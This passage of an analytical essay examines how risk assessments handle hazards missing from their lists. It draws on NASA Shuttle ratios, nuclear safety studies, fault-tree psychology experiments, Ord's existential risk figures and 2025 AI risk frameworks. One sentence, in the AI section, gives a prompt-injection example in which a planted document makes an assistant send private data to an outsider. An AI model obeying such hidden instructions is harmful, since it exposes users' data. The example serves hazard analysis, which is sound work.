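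These ratios are based on actual failures, so they are better evidence than anything a single plant can supply, but they also reflect hazards that people had already imagined. Benjamin and colleagues class both Shuttle disasters as "underappreciated" scenarios. Engineers knew about the leaking seals and the falling foam but misjudged how dangerous they were. The factor of five therefore mostly measures misjudgement of known hazards. It also leaves out any hazard that was present on all 135 flights but never caused an accident or a near miss, because neither calculation includes such hazards.

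Benjamin and colleagues defend using a ratio because safety measures often have general effects, so reducing the known risk tends to reduce the unknown risk as well. After Columbia, for instance, NASA began scanning the Shuttle's surface in orbit for foam damage, and the scans could also reveal damage from tiny meteoroids. But the estimate of known risk also falls when analysts search less thoroughly, and the ratio then produces a smaller allowance for unforeseen hazards. A team that overlooked fire and flood would report a known risk of 0.004 instead of 0.008, and with a ratio of 4 its catch-all would be 0.016 instead of 0.032.

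### A probability for the model's own completeness

In their proposal for adding "unknown failure causes" to fault trees, Everett and Dezfuli treat the result of a PRA as evidence about the total risk. They define a completeness factor as the share of the total risk that the assessment has found:

$$C = \frac{P_K}{P_T}$$

where $P_K$ is the probability of failure from known causes and $P_T$ the probability from all causes. With a catch-all of 0.002, the plant's analysts are claiming that $C$ = 0.008/0.010, or 80%. If it were 30%, the total would be about 0.027 and the catch-all about 0.019.

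Since nobody knows $C$ exactly, Everett and Dezfuli give it a probability distribution. They also ask experts how likely the system is to fail from any cause, judging by experience of similar systems. Launch vehicles have never become much safer than one failure in 200 launches, for example, so engineers should doubt that a new design will fail less than once in 500. Bayes' theorem then combines the experts' view with the PRA result, using the distribution for $C$ to determine how probable that result would be for each possible value of the total risk. Finally, they work backwards to the probability of failure from unknown causes:

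$$P_U = \frac{P_T - P_K}{1 - P_K}$$

In Everett and Dezfuli's illustration, the PRA gives an average failure probability of 0.1, the experts expect 0.3, and completeness averages 0.3. They report a combined estimate of 0.32 for the total failure probability. Putting the averages into the formula gives about 0.24 for unknown causes. A manager who would accept a risk of 0.2 would approve this system based on the PRA alone but reject it based on the combined estimate.

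The illustration is not much of a test, because its inputs already agreed. A PRA result of 0.1 at 30% completeness implies a total of about 0.33, close to what the experts expected anyway. The choice of 30% also has a familiar source. Everett and Dezfuli describe it as roughly consistent with NASA's guidelines for new systems built under moderate to significant time pressure, such as the Shuttle. The method therefore passes on the evidence from the Shuttle and the rockets without adding to it, and a team with no comparable history would have to guess. (Experiments on how well people notice gaps in fault trees give little reason to trust such guesses.)

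The method does allow later evidence to change the estimate. In an ordinary PRA, a hundred successful launches barely change the result, because the probabilities come from data on components. Everett and Dezfuli's model includes a term for unknown causes, and successful launches lower it considerably, since a common hidden fault would probably have caused a failure by then.

Tosoni, Salo and Zio (2019), in *Scenario comprehensiveness in risk analysis*, calculate a lower and an upper bound on the risk instead of a single figure. They count a set of scenarios as comprehensive enough if the safety limit falls outside the bounds. A range of 0.008 to 0.015 for the plant would fail this test, because the limit of 0.009 lies inside it. In their example, an invented assessment of a nuclear waste site, even the narrower of two ranges ran from 3.3% to 86%. The bounds reflect uncertainty about the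 factors in the model, so a factor that nobody had thought to include would not widen them.

### Ord's one in thirty

Sometimes analysts have no comparable history. In *The Precipice* (2020), Ord estimates the chance that various hazards will cause an existential catastrophe within a century, meaning the destruction of humanity's long-term potential, for example through extinction or an irreversible collapse. He puts the chance from "unforeseen anthropogenic risks", dangers of human origin that nobody has yet identified, at about 1 in 30. His total for all hazards is 1 in 6, so this catch-all makes up a fifth of it, the same share as in the invented plant.

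Ord supports the figure with an argument from history, which *The Importance of Unknown Existential Risks* quotes. He argues that leading scientists asked in 1930 to list the existential risks of the next hundred years would have missed most of those in his book. He also has not seen the discovery of new risks slow down. However, in the interview by Wiblin and colleagues, he said he had tried to keep his subjective estimates apart from the scientific ones, and that reading the book would not compel anyone to accept them. He gave numbers because a word like "serious" could mean one in a million to one reader and one in ten to another.

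The history makes it likely that people will discover new hazards this century, but an estimate of 1 in 30 also requires a judgement about how deadly those hazards will be. Ord puts the risk from nuclear war at 1 in 1,000, so ten new hazards that dangerous would add up to only about 1 in 100. A single new hazard as dangerous as engineered pandemics, which he puts at 1 in 30, would be enough on its own. *The Importance of Unknown Existential Risks* notes that the more recently discovered risks in Ord's table tend to be larger, which might suggest that the next will be large too. However, the sizes in that table are mostly Ord's judgements, so the pattern is not independent evidence.

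*We should expect to worry more about speculative risks* argues that when people first hear of a plausible threat to human survival, they may reasonably give it a probability of around 10%. If they can study the threat, that figure will usually fall. Climate scientists have temperature records and tested models, so estimates of the risk from climate change can fall, whereas estimates for more speculative threats stay near where they started. The post does not call this irrational, since a threat that nobody can investigate may be worse than it looks. One reader objected that 10% is too high a starting point, because nearly all such alarms turn out to be false. Unforeseen risks are the extreme case, because nobody can study one until somebody foresees it, and by then it no longer counts as unforeseen.

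Ord wrote that each of his estimates "could easily be a factor of 3 higher or lower", but *Some thoughts on Toby Ord's existential risk estimates* suggests that even the order of magnitude may be uncertain for many of them. This seems right for the estimate for unforeseen risks, since the argument about 1930 gives no basis for choosing between 1 in 30 and 1 in 300.

The scarcity of smaller disasters from unforeseen technologies is only weak evidence against an estimate such as a 3% chance that these technologies will destroy humanity's future this century. One might expect them to cause lesser catastrophes first, but most of them presumably do not exist yet. Even where there is a record of smaller events, it may be little help in estimating the risk of extreme ones. In *Eight reasons that existential risk estimates are so uncertain*, titotal argues that data on smaller events are mostly unreliable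 in the range that matters for extinction.

### What it takes for evidence to correct the number

The Good-Turing estimate is the easiest of these figures to check. If it is right, about six of the plant's next 40 incidents should be of new kinds, or slightly fewer, because a kind that appears early in the 40 is no longer new if it recurs. If 15 of them are new, either the estimate was wrong or the plant has changed. The pooled version of Laplace's rule can also be checked, but more slowly. At a rate of 0.002, a group of 50 plants should have an unforeseen accident about once in ten years, so it would take decades to show that the true rate was twice as high.

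NASA's ratios gain only one new comparison between the risk engineers knew about and the risk they later found with each new rocket or spacecraft programme, and Benjamin and colleagues had only a handful. The completeness factor depends on the same comparisons, although operating experience can correct the estimate for a particular system once it is in use. For the model-error formula, auditors could re-examine old assessments to find out how often they were unsound, but they would need accident records to estimate the risk when an assessment is unsound. Ord's figure cannot be checked against a series of similar centuries. A safe century would hardly distinguish 1 in 30 from 1 in 300, and after a catastrophe there may be nobody left to revise the estimate.

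All the methods that learn from experience also assume that the system stays much the same, or at least changes in a regular way. The Shuttle violated this assumption when NASA changed how it applied foam to the external tank, to comply with a directive against using Freon. From mission STS-88 onwards, far more debris struck the orbiter. In the hindsight model, this increased total risk by about 80%. Anyone counting successful flights would have become slightly more confident just as the Shuttle became much more dangerous. AI developers alter their systems far more often than NASA altered the Shuttle, so the assumption is even harder to defend for AI.

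The plant's analysts could therefore defend 0.002 if they had the pooled record of 50 similar plants and had made no major changes to their own. If they then installed a new cooling system, the old record would not cover faults the system introduced. They would have to raise the catch-all probability by judgement, or borrow a ratio from other new designs, until the modified plant had built up its own record.

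## How much have risk assessments left out, and do people notice?

Nuclear power has one of the longest records for checking a risk assessment against later events. Analysts published a probability of core melt for American reactors in 1975, and several serious reactor accidents have happened around the world since then. Researchers can check whether the cause of each accident was on the analysts' list. In fields without such a record, experts have to use their judgement to estimate the probability of the catch-all, and psychologists have tested how well people judge what a list leaves out.

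### What the 1975 study covered

The NRC's *Reactor Safety Study* (1975), or WASH-1400, was the first PRA of its kind. The Atomic Energy Commission, the NRC's predecessor, started it in 1972 under Norman Rasmussen, a nuclear engineer at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology. It took 60 people three years and cost about four million dollars. Some officials had doubts from the start. The American Nuclear Society's history *The origins of The Reactor Safety Study* quotes one of them, Hanauer, asking, "Do we dare undertake such a study till we really know how?"

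Rasmussen's team analysed two water-cooled reactors in detail and extended the results to the 100 plants they expected to be running by about 1980. They screened thousands of accident paths, including some that began with earthquakes, floods and tornadoes. They put the probability of a core melt at about 1 in 20,000 per reactor-year (one reactor running for one year), with an uncertainty range from 1 in 100,000 to 1 in 4,000.

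The team admitted that nobody could prove the list complete, but thought it unlikely that they had missed an accident that would change the overall risk much. This was partly because a large release of radioactivity requires the fuel to melt, and engineers know the physics of how fuel melts. That is a better argument than having looked hard, because it means that even an unlisted hazard would have to melt the fuel to cause a large release. But it doesn't limit the number of ways a plant could lose its cooling. The invented plant's jellyfish, for example, would melt the fuel by a process that reactor engineers already understand.

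### What the reviewers said about completeness

In 1977 the NRC asked seven outside reviewers, led by Harold Lewis, to assess the study. Lewis, Budnitz and colleagues (1978), in *Risk Assessment Review Group Report to the U.S. Nuclear Regulatory Commission*, approved of event trees and fault trees as a method but were much less happy with how Rasmussen's team had applied them. They considered it "conceptually impossible" for such trees to be complete in a mathematical sense. They thought the important question was whether analysts could show with reasonable assurance that the omissions were small. They counted an omission as significant if it would at least double the overall risk, and they knew of no sequence discovered since 1975 that did.

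The reviewers disagreed about what this silence meant. Some concluded that unidentified sequences would multiply the estimated risk by a small factor at most. Others had a "nagging uncertainty" that something would turn up. One member, Frank von Hippel, doubted that anyone could be highly confident that the combined probability of all known and unknown sequences was well below the limit set by experience. American reactors had then run for several hundred reactor-years without a core melt, which suggested a rate below one in several hundred per reactor-year, but not one as low as the model's estimate of 1 in 20,000. Everyone had to rely on the model for the remaining factor of nearly 100.

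Lewis and colleagues were certain that the study's factor of five understated the uncertainty, though they couldn't say by how much. They also couldn't tell whether its estimate of 1 in 20,000 was too high or too low, because some errors raised it and others lowered it. The study had probably given too little weight to single causes that disable several systems at once. It had also left out operators' ability to improvise in an emergency, and omitted safeguards like this can offset omitted hazards.

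In January 1979 the NRC withdrew any past endorsement of the study's executive summary, the part that contained the assurance about overlooked accidents.

### Three accidents and the list

The fire at the Browns Ferry plant in Alabama broke out in March 1975, between the study's draft and its final version. A worker looking for air leaks with a candle set fire to the insulation around cables. The fire disabled systems that were supposed to back each other up, partly because the builders had broken the rules for separating those systems' cables. After five and a half hours, the operators had lost control of all eleven pressure relief valves, and the only pump still adding water to the reactor was meant for another purpose. They repaired the valves in time and shut the reactor down safely.

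Browns Ferry involved a hazard, fire, that analysts had imagined but dismissed. Lewis and colleagues found that the study had not treated fire as an important way for accidents to start, and they were unconvinced by the conclusion that fires contributed almost nothing to the risk.

The final report did include an analysis of the fire, which put the chance that it would have led to a core melt at 1 in 300. The reviewers objected that the calculation treated the failure of the last four relief valves as random, when the valves had run out of compressed air. By the same reasoning, they said, a car that went 250 miles on one tank of petrol would have a 15% chance of going 500 miles on the next. So even after the accident had led analysts to include fire, their model misdescribed how it caused damage.

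The accident at Three Mile Island, in Pennsylvania, followed in March 1979. A routine fault in the supply of cooling water shut the reactor down, a relief valve stuck open, and the operators misread the situation and cut back the emergency cooling. About half the core melted. *I Still Have Nightmares About That Class* (Siu, 2021), a talk by a senior NRC adviser, describes the accident as an unlikely combination of likely events.

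Rasmussen's list included all of these factors, and his team had concluded that unplanned shutdowns, small coolant leaks and human errors contributed substantially to the risk. Six months before the accident, Lewis and colleagues had complained that the NRC's research and regulation did not adequately reflect this finding. The study's overall probability of a core melt now looks too low, since it implied only a 2.5% chance of one in 500 reactor-years, roughly what American plants had accumulated by the time of the accident. However, the team had analysed only one pressurised-water reactor, and the damaged reactor came from a different manufacturer, so nobody had calculated a figure for its design.

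In March 2011, an earthquake cut off outside power to the Fukushima Daiichi plant in Japan, and a tsunami then flooded its backup generators. Three reactors melted down. Siu classes the accident as an extremely unlikely catastrophe, but the hazard, like the fire at Browns Ferry, had been imagined and dismissed. In 2008, engineers at the plant's owner, TEPCO, calculated that a tsunami could reach more than 15 metres at the site, which had defences for less than six. Managers asked for further study instead of building higher defences.

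One part of the accident does look more like an oversight. Before the tsunami arrived, the operators of Unit 1 were switching an emergency cooling system on and off by hand because it was cooling the reactor faster than the rules allowed. When the power failed, they also lost the instruments that showed whether its valves were open. Garrick (2018), in *The Challenges (and Opportunities) Facing the Risk Sciences*, blames the loss of cooling on a failure to fully understand how the valves' safety logic worked in such conditions. A row for "tsunami", "loss of all power" or "anything else" would not have contained that detail. The type of accident was familiar, but something unforeseen happened within it, as in Greco's example of the poker player who wins the hand and is shot.

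So someone had imagined the kind of hazard behind each of the three accidents. This is weak evidence that unimagined hazards are rare. Laplace's rule would still give the next accident a one-in-five chance of having an unimagined cause, mostly because the rule assumes a uniform prior. The classification may also overstate what the analysts foresaw, because investigators search for people who gave warnings and can find one after almost any accident. The people who drew up the list of hazards may not have considered one that a single engineer described in a memo.

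### Predicted and observed rates

Siu puts the world's experience at about 18,700 reactor-years by 2021 and lists three accidents at power plants: Three Mile Island, Chernobyl and Fukushima. The observed rate depends on whether one counts accidents or melted reactors, and on which plants one includes.

| What is counted | Number | Reactor-years | Observed rate | Expected number at 1 in 20,000 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
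| Accidents at US plants, 1969–2019 | 1 | 4,360 | 1 in 4,360 | 0.2 |
| Accidents worldwide to 2021 | 3 | 18,700 | 1 in 6,200 | 0.9 |
| Reactors damaged worldwide to 2021 | 5 | 18,700 | 1 in 3,700 | 0.9 |

The American line is the fairest test, because Rasmussen's team made no claims about Soviet reactors. If their figure was right, the chance of at least one core melt in 4,360 reactor-years was about 20%, so a single accident is only weak evidence against it. The worldwide count of accidents is harder to explain by luck, since the chance of three or more would be about 7%. Counting reactors instead of accidents gives a higher rate, but the three at Fukushima are not independent evidence because the same tsunami caused them all to fail. The first two observed rates fall within the study's range, near its upper end of 1 in 4,000, and the third is just outside it.

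Other counting rules give different rates. Lelieveld, Kunkel and Lawrence (2012) studied major releases of radioactivity, so they left out Three Mile Island, where the containment building held. They counted one reactor at Chernobyl and three at Fukushima in about 14,500 reactor-years, or one per 3,625 reactor-years. Also including partial melting at early prototypes, such as the Fermi 1 reactor near Detroit in 1966, gives a higher rate still.

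Defenders of the industry reply that these figures mix old plants with new ones. Rasmussen's team made a similar point in 1975, when they refused to multiply their estimate by 1,000 to predict accidents among the 1,000 reactors that might exist in 2000, because they expected later plants to be safer. Siu also warns that changes in design and operation make old data less relevant. For example, according to Lewis and colleagues, an automatic pump trip made one type of core melt ten times less likely in the boiling-water reactor that Rasmussen's team studied, and many other reactors lacked this feature in 1975.

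The reply is a good reason not to use 1 in 3,700 as the risk of a reactor built today, but it also removes most of the evidence that the lower estimates for new reactors are right. In a world with 440 reactors, the chance of at least one core melt in 30 years would be 73% if the average risk were 1 in 10,000 per reactor per year, and 12% if it were 1 in 100,000. Thirty years without a core melt would therefore favour the lower figure by only about three to one, and the industry could by then make the same reply, that the plants had changed.

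As with the Space Shuttle, having more accidents than predicted doesn't show that the list was missing a hazard. In the nuclear cases, most of the causes were hazards that were listed with too low a probability, or that someone had considered and set aside. An analyst who raised the catch-all's probability to account for all the extra accidents would be using it to correct mistakes in the estimates for fire and flood.

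### Omissions that people know about

Garrick, who with Kaplan had proposed the "other" category in 1981, said in his 2018 address that the main criticism of quantitative risk analysis is that "our risk assessments are not complete". He blamed a lack of will more than a lack of imagination. Analysts know how to make fuller assessments, he said, but "we just choose not to do them", often because the regulations don't require them.

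Garrick's examples of what assessments should cover are all things that people can name: accidents that affect several reactors at one site, failures of roads and communications, sabotage, land contamination, and the steps operators might take to recover control.

*Joint Nuclear Regulatory Commission and Electric Power Research Institute Workshop* (2012), from the NRC and the American utilities' research body (EPRI), records 133 sources of uncertainty in four areas of nuclear PRA. Fires inside the plant accounted for 59 of them, 37 years after the fire at Browns Ferry. Only six of the topics that the report discusses in detail come under "completeness", including operators restoring a function that a fire has knocked out. The small number is not surprising, since experts can list only the omissions they are aware of.

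### A car that won't start

After analysts have added everything they can name, someone still has to judge how much is missing. In *Fault Trees*, Fischhoff, Slovic and Lichtenstein (1978) tested how well people do this, using the example of a car that fails to start. They also describe the experiments in *Facts vs. Fears* (Slovic, Fischhoff and Lichtenstein, 1980).

College students looked at a tree diagram of possible causes of delayed trips and estimated how many of every 100 delays each branch accounted for. One group saw the full tree, which had six named branches (battery, starting system, fuel system, ignition system, other engine problems, and mischief) and a seventh for "all other problems". Two other groups each saw a tree with three of the named branches removed. The instructions warned everyone that the named causes probably didn't cover all the possibilities.

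Students who saw the full tree attributed 7.8% of failures to "all other problems" and another 39% to the starting system, the ignition and mischief, the three branches missing from one of the pruned trees. Students who saw that pruned tree should therefore have attributed about 46.8% to "all other problems", because that branch now had to cover the missing causes as well. Instead, they gave it roughly 15%, a result Slovic and colleagues summed up as "out of sight, out of mind". Around four fifths of the missing share went to the three causes still shown on the tree.

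In a second study, they found the same thing and also asked people how often cars fail to start for any reason. People who saw a pruned tree gave lower estimates than people who saw the full one. This result is more worrying for a risk assessment because, if it carries over, a regulator who reads a shorter list of hazards will think the plant safer, even if the list has a row at the bottom saying it is incomplete.

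The psychologists repeated the experiment with professional car mechanics, who had about 15 years' experience on average, and found them almost as insensitive to the missing branches as the students were. The mechanics must have seen hundreds of ignition faults, but the possibility seems not to have come to mind when the diagram omitted it.

*Where Is the Fault in Fault-Trees* (Russo and Kolzow, 1994) tested three explanations for the shortfall. The first is availability, the tendency to judge things as likely when examples come to mind easily. The second is ambiguity. A student who sees no ignition branch may file a bad spark plug under "other engine problems" instead of "all other problems", which would lower the share given to "all other problems" even though she had forgotten nothing. The third is credibility. People may assume that whoever drew the diagram included the important causes,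 and the original instructions encouraged this by calling the named branches "major".

If credibility is the explanation, the students made a fairly reasonable mistake in trusting a diagram that the experimenters had deliberately left incomplete. Readers of a real PRA likewise assume that competent engineers have listed the main hazards. They will usually be right, but their trust makes them less likely to question a list that has a serious gap.

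Participants would have recognised every missing branch at once, so the experiments measure how badly people allow for causes they know about but aren't thinking of. A catch-all also has to cover hazards that no one has imagined. It would be surprising if people allowed for these better, but nobody can run the equivalent experiment, because the experimenter would have to know what was missing.

### Unpacking and dividing

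Amos Tversky and Derek Koehler offered a general account of such results in 1994, which they called support theory. Their idea is that people judge descriptions of events, not the events themselves. Each description $A$ has some amount of support $s(A)$, which reflects how strong the evidence for it seems, and the judged probability of $A$ rather than $B$ is

$$P(A, B) = \frac{s(A)}{s(A) + s(B)}$$

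If $A$ is a broad description that covers two narrower and mutually exclusive ones, $A_1$ and $A_2$, the theory says that

$$s(A) \le s(A_1) + s(A_2)$$

People tend to judge a category to be more probable when it is broken into parts, because the parts remind them of possibilities or make those possibilities more vivid. In one experiment, people estimated that 58% of deaths were due to natural causes. When others estimated heart disease, cancer and other natural causes separately, the three figures added up to 73%.

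Tversky and Koehler also reported a study in which physicians at Stanford judged a catch-all. The physicians read about a woman with abdominal pain. Some assigned probabilities to two named diagnoses and "none of the above", and gave "none of the above" 50% on average. Others saw the same options plus three more named diagnoses, and gave those three and "none of the above" a total of 69%. Those four options covered the same illnesses as the first group's "none of the above". *Fault Trees* reports an earlier example of the same effect, in which people judged a branch more important when it was shown as two separate branches.

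Sloman, Rottenstreich and colleagues (2004) later found, however, that unpacking a category into typical examples made little difference to its judged probability, while unpacking it into weak, atypical ones lowered it. An analyst who tries to make the catch-all vivid by writing "jellyfish in the intake, or any other unlisted accident" might therefore get a lower probability than if she had written only "any unlisted accident".

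Craig Fox and Robert Clemen (2005) proposed that people start by dividing the probability equally among whatever categories they see and then adjust too little for what they know. They called the result partition dependence. It was weaker in people who knew more about the subject but still appeared among leading experts in decision analysis. They argued that the earlier explanations of the car experiment could not fully account for it. The figures from that experiment fit their idea reasonably well. An equal split gives each branch 14% in the full tree and 25% in the pruned one, a 1.75-fold increase, close to the doubling the students produced. However, Reichelson and colleagues reported that grouping options differently did not reliably change what consumers chose, though choosing products is a different task from judging probabilities.

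### A catch-all set by experts

Suppose experts set the plant's catch-all by looking at its four rows and judging what share of serious accidents belongs in the last one. The figure of 0.002 corresponds to a 20% share, not far from the 25% that an equal split would give. It may reflect the experts' knowledge of power plants or just the number of rows.

A simple model shows how much this could matter. Suppose the experts believe, on careful consideration, that 15% of serious accidents would be of an unlisted kind, but their answers fall halfway between this and an equal split. With four rows, an equal split gives the catch-all 25%, so they say 20%. If somebody then divides the three listed hazards into 19 finer ones, without adding hazards or changing their total of 0.008, an equal split gives each of the 20 rows 5%, and the experts say 10%. The catch-all falls from 0.002 to about 0.0009 and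 the total from 0.010 to 0.0089. This is just under the regulator's limit of 0.009, so the plant gets its licence although only the layout of the table has changed.

Analysts can't correct for the bias without knowing roughly how much is missing, which is the quantity the experts were supposed to estimate. The students moved only about a fifth of the missing share into "all other problems", which might suggest multiplying the analysts' 0.002 by five. But the psychologists had removed branches that accounted for 39% of failures, and partition dependence predicts the opposite error when very little is missing. If only 1% of serious accidents had unlisted causes, experts who started from an equal split among four rows would probably give the catch-all too much.

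Asking for a range instead of a single figure doesn't solve the problem, because experts tend to make their ranges too narrow. Slovic and colleagues report that when people give limits that should contain the true value 98% of the time, the value falls outside them in 20% to 50% of cases. In another study, seven internationally known engineers predicted how high an embankment could go before its clay foundation failed. Each gave a range intended to have a 50% chance of containing the true height, which fell outside all seven ranges. Slovic and colleagues also report that Rasmussen's team set some of its limits by the same procedure, which may help explain why the reviewers found them too narrow.

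Experts can estimate the frequency of serious accidents from all causes before they see the list, as Everett and Dezfuli's method allows, so that seeing it doesn't lead them to overlook the causes it omits. Suppose they estimate 0.012, based on accidents at similar plants. Subtracting the listed 0.008 leaves 0.004 for the catch-all, twice the analysts' figure. If they estimate 0.006, which is less than the listed total, either their estimate is too low or some of the listed probabilities are too high, and the analysts have to find out which before they publish a total. The experts can still forget causes when they estimate the total, but they can check it against accident records.

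## How do AI risk assessments deal with hazards missing from their lists?

AI has no accident record like the nuclear industry's, which covers 18,700 reactor-years, and the catastrophes that worry analysts most have never happened. Researchers have nevertheless begun to adapt PRA to AI. Two detailed proposals from 2025 acknowledge that no list of AI hazards can be complete. Both offer ways to make the list longer, but neither describes a calculation that includes a number for the hazards still missing.

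### Searching with a taxonomy

Assessors can't divide a modern AI model into parts with known failure rates, as a nuclear analyst can divide a plant into pumps and valves, so they need another way to organise their search for hazards. *Adapting Probabilistic Risk Assessment for AI* (Wisakanto, Rogero and colleagues, 2025) describes a framework called "PRA for AI", in which assessors start from four broad aspects of a system: its capabilities, such as planning; its knowledge of particular fields, such as biochemistry; its "affordances", such as an internet connection, which let it act on the world; and the areas of life in which it could do harm.

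Each aspect divides into narrower ones, down to individual hazards. Wisakanto and colleagues intend the upper levels to cover everything, but list the hazards at the bottom only as examples. Assessors have to add their own for the system they are studying, using incident databases, catalogues of hacking techniques, outside experts and suggestions from language models.

Assessors use several exercises to think of more hazards. In one, they imagine that a single aspect reaches the highest level plausible for the system while the others stay fixed, and ask what new harm becomes possible. In another, they consider what could go wrong if the system fails at a task and if it succeeds. They also look for dangerous combinations, such as detailed knowledge of cybersecurity in a system with privileged access to a network. They then trace each hazard forwards from the system to the harm, or backwards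 from the harm to the system. For example, someone might plant a misleading document in the files that an AI assistant consults. The assistant might later retrieve it, follow an instruction hidden in the text and send private data to an outsider.

Assessors estimate the likelihood of individual scenarios, so a hazard gets no probability if nobody writes a scenario for it. The upper levels of the taxonomy therefore don't serve as a catch-all, even though almost any future disaster would fit under one of the headings. A disaster with an unimagined cause would still harm people, institutions or the environment, just as a core melt with an unimagined cause would still be a serious accident.

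Wisakanto and colleagues also sort risks by whether people are aware of them and whether they understand them. An "unknown known" is a risk that existing knowledge could explain but assessors have overlooked, like the tsunami that any oceanographer could have warned the planner on the island about. A "known unknown" is a risk that people expect but don't understand, such as a sudden jump in what AI systems can do. They say that their taxonomy helps assessors find both kinds of risk, but they do not say this of "unknown unknowns", which nobody is aware of or understands. For those, they recommend exploring possible failures, repeating the assessment, and "allowing for ample buffer in risk assessed".

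### What happens to the buffer

This advice gives no size for the buffer, and the calculation that Wisakanto and colleagues describe has no step for adding one. Assessors give each scenario a severity level from 1 to 6 and a likelihood level from 0 to 8. The top likelihood level covers odds from 1:1 to 1:10, and the bottom one events rarer than one in a trillion. Wisakanto and colleagues prefer these broad bands because an exact probability for an unprecedented event would suggest more precision than anyone has. A table converts each pair of levels into a risk level from 0 to 9. The final report card shows the highest risk level in each group of aspects and overall.

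Because the result is a maximum instead of a sum, adding an ordinary catch-all might not change it. Suppose the analysts of the invented nuclear plant used this method, treated all their accidents as equally severe, and had a likelihood band that ran from 1 in 1,000 to 1 in 100. The pipe break, the fire, the flood and the catch-all of 0.002 would all fall within that band, so adding the catch-all would leave the result unchanged. In the ordinary total, the same entry caused the plant to lose its licence. A buffer could affect a maximum only if someone rated it above every listed scenario or raised the final level directly.

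A maximum can also understate the combined risk of listed hazards. If twenty mutually exclusive accidents each have a probability of 0.004, their total probability is 0.08, which belongs in the next band up, but the maximum is still 0.004. Readers can partly correct for this using the assessment's second table, which counts the scenarios at each combination of severity and likelihood.

The method has some built-in caution. When team members disagree, they compare their reasons and report the highest estimate that survives the discussion. This may leave some margin for unlisted hazards, but the size of that margin depends on how much the team disagreed about the hazards it knew, which may have little to do with how many it missed.

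Assessors can also choose how deeply to search. The quickest assessments cover only broad groups of aspects, while the most thorough examine individual aspects and how they interact. If a thorough assessment keeps every scenario from a quick one and adds more, its maximum can't fall. A developer who searches less may therefore get a better score, even though a quick search probably misses more. The report card records the type of assessment, so an alert reader could allow for this, but the score itself isn't adjusted. A long search that finds nothing new can't improve the score, whereas the probability assigned to a well-judged catch-all should fall after such a search.

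Wisakanto and colleagues acknowledge that their framework cannot "completely address unknown unknowns". They also warn that ready-made categories may anchor assessors and make unusual risks harder to imagine, much as students and mechanics given the pruned fault tree overlooked ignition faults. They report favourable comments from risk experts, but the spreadsheet that implements the framework was an early version in initial user testing. They left the question of how well assessors cover the hazards to future studies.

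### Writing scenarios and pricing them

*Dark Speculation* (Carpenter, Ezell and colleagues, 2025) proposes that some organisation should continually produce scenarios for AI like one that the US Terrorism Risk Insurance Program once gave insurers. The program asked them what they would lose if a car bomb spread radioactive caesium over part of Atlanta. No such attack had ever happened, but the request specified the street corner, time of day and wind direction.

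They divide catastrophes into those people have observed, those people have only imagined, and those nobody has imagined. In each round, an agency writes one detailed scenario, and a separate community of insurance underwriters estimates its likelihood and potential damage. The agency combines these figures with estimates for real events, publishes the result and begins another round. The aim is to counter what Nassim Taleb calls the Lucretius problem, the tendency to assume that nothing can be worse than the worst event so far.

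Carpenter and colleagues want the scenarios to be detailed and to include a point at which someone could have prevented the disaster, because this shows where a safeguard might help. They also want the writers and the underwriters to work independently. A writer may be carried away by a frightening story, but a sceptical underwriter can calm fears by giving it a probability close to zero. But if the underwriters share the writer's alarm, their inflated estimate could push the total past the level at which a regulator would delay or ban a technology.

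The Atlanta exercise is a precedent for only half of this work. Insurers were asked mainly about losses, which they could estimate from the buildings and workers they covered in the area, and not about how likely the attack was. The probability of a bomb on that exact corner at that exact hour is almost zero, so underwriters would have to estimate the frequency of a whole class of similar attacks, and their estimate would depend on how broadly they defined the class. The detail in a scenario may also inflate their estimates, as unpacking a category often did in the experiments.

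### A model with the unimagined part left out

Carpenter and colleagues treat catastrophes as sudden losses that arrive at random. If $N(t)$ catastrophes of one kind have happened by time $t$, and the $i$th causes a loss of $Z_i$, the total loss is

$$J(t) = \sum_{i=1}^{N(t)} Z_i$$

If such catastrophes happen $\lambda$ times a year on average and the mean loss is $\xi$, the expected loss is $\lambda\xi$ a year. The agency's estimate adds the expected losses from observed catastrophes ($O$) and imagined ones ($I$):

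$$\hat{R} = \hat{\lambda}_O\,\hat{\xi}_O + \hat{\lambda}_I\,\hat{\xi}_I$$

Carpenter and colleagues call this the "process-knowable risk estimate". It leaves out gradual harm, which they deliberately set aside, and anything nobody has imagined.

Suppose that AI-assisted attacks on banks have happened twice in ten years and cost £200 million each time, and that an agency has also imagined an attack on the electricity grid. The table includes a third catastrophe that nobody has thought of, with figures only an all-knowing observer could supply.

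| Catastrophe | Yearly rate | Mean loss | Expected yearly loss |
|---|---|---|---|
| Observed: attack on banks | 0.2 | £200 million | £40 million |
| Imagined: attack on the grid | 0.01 | £10 billion | £100 million |
| Not yet imagined | 0.002 | £50 billion | £100 million |
| Total | | | £240 million |

The agency reports £140 million. Carpenter and colleagues compare it with an analyst who does no organised speculation but still picks up some fraction $\pi$ of the imagined risk. They give her error as

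$$(\pi - 1)\,\hat{\lambda}_I\,\hat{\xi}_I$$

If $\pi$ is 0.3, her error is −0.7 × £100 million, or −£70 million, and she reports only £70 million. They show that this advantage of organised speculation is largest in the early rounds if the other analyst gradually improves.

But the formula measures how far she falls short of the agency's figure, not of the true £240 million. Carpenter and colleagues ignore the unimagined part because nobody can detect it, which is fair if neither analyst allows for it. In a footnote they concede that an analyst who has speculated a great deal may become overconfident and underestimate what is left, while one who has not may assume that it is very large. Suppose the second analyst adds £150 million for "anything else" and reports £220 million. She is now closer to the truth than the agency, but only by guessing, and she could just as easily have guessed £15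 million or £1.5 billion. Still, a longer list does not guarantee a better total if the people who compile it stop allowing for what it omits.

If the agency thinks of the third catastrophe in its next round and the underwriters price it correctly, the agency's estimate will rise from £140 million to £240 million, even though the world has not become more dangerous. The plant's total rose in the same way when its analysts, who had no catch-all, discovered the jellyfish hazard.

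Carpenter and colleagues leave out a catch-all because, they argue, probabilities apply only to events that people can articulate, though they note that not all probability theorists accept this. If de Canson's defence of catch-alls is right, this requirement is too strict. The agency could then include a catch-all for unimagined hazards in its model, but it would still have to justify the probability it assigned to them.

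### When to stop imagining

Each round costs money, so the agency must decide when to stop. Carpenter and colleagues advise it to run another round if the expected benefits, such as better estimates and ideas for safeguards, at least equal the cost of writing and pricing a scenario. They note that these benefits depend heavily on what the agency expects from the next catastrophe nobody has yet imagined. The agency therefore needs a view of the unimagined catastrophes to decide whether to continue, even though its risk estimate has no entry for them. If it stops because another round isn't worth the cost, it implies that the remaining risk is small, too hard to find, or not worth knowing about.

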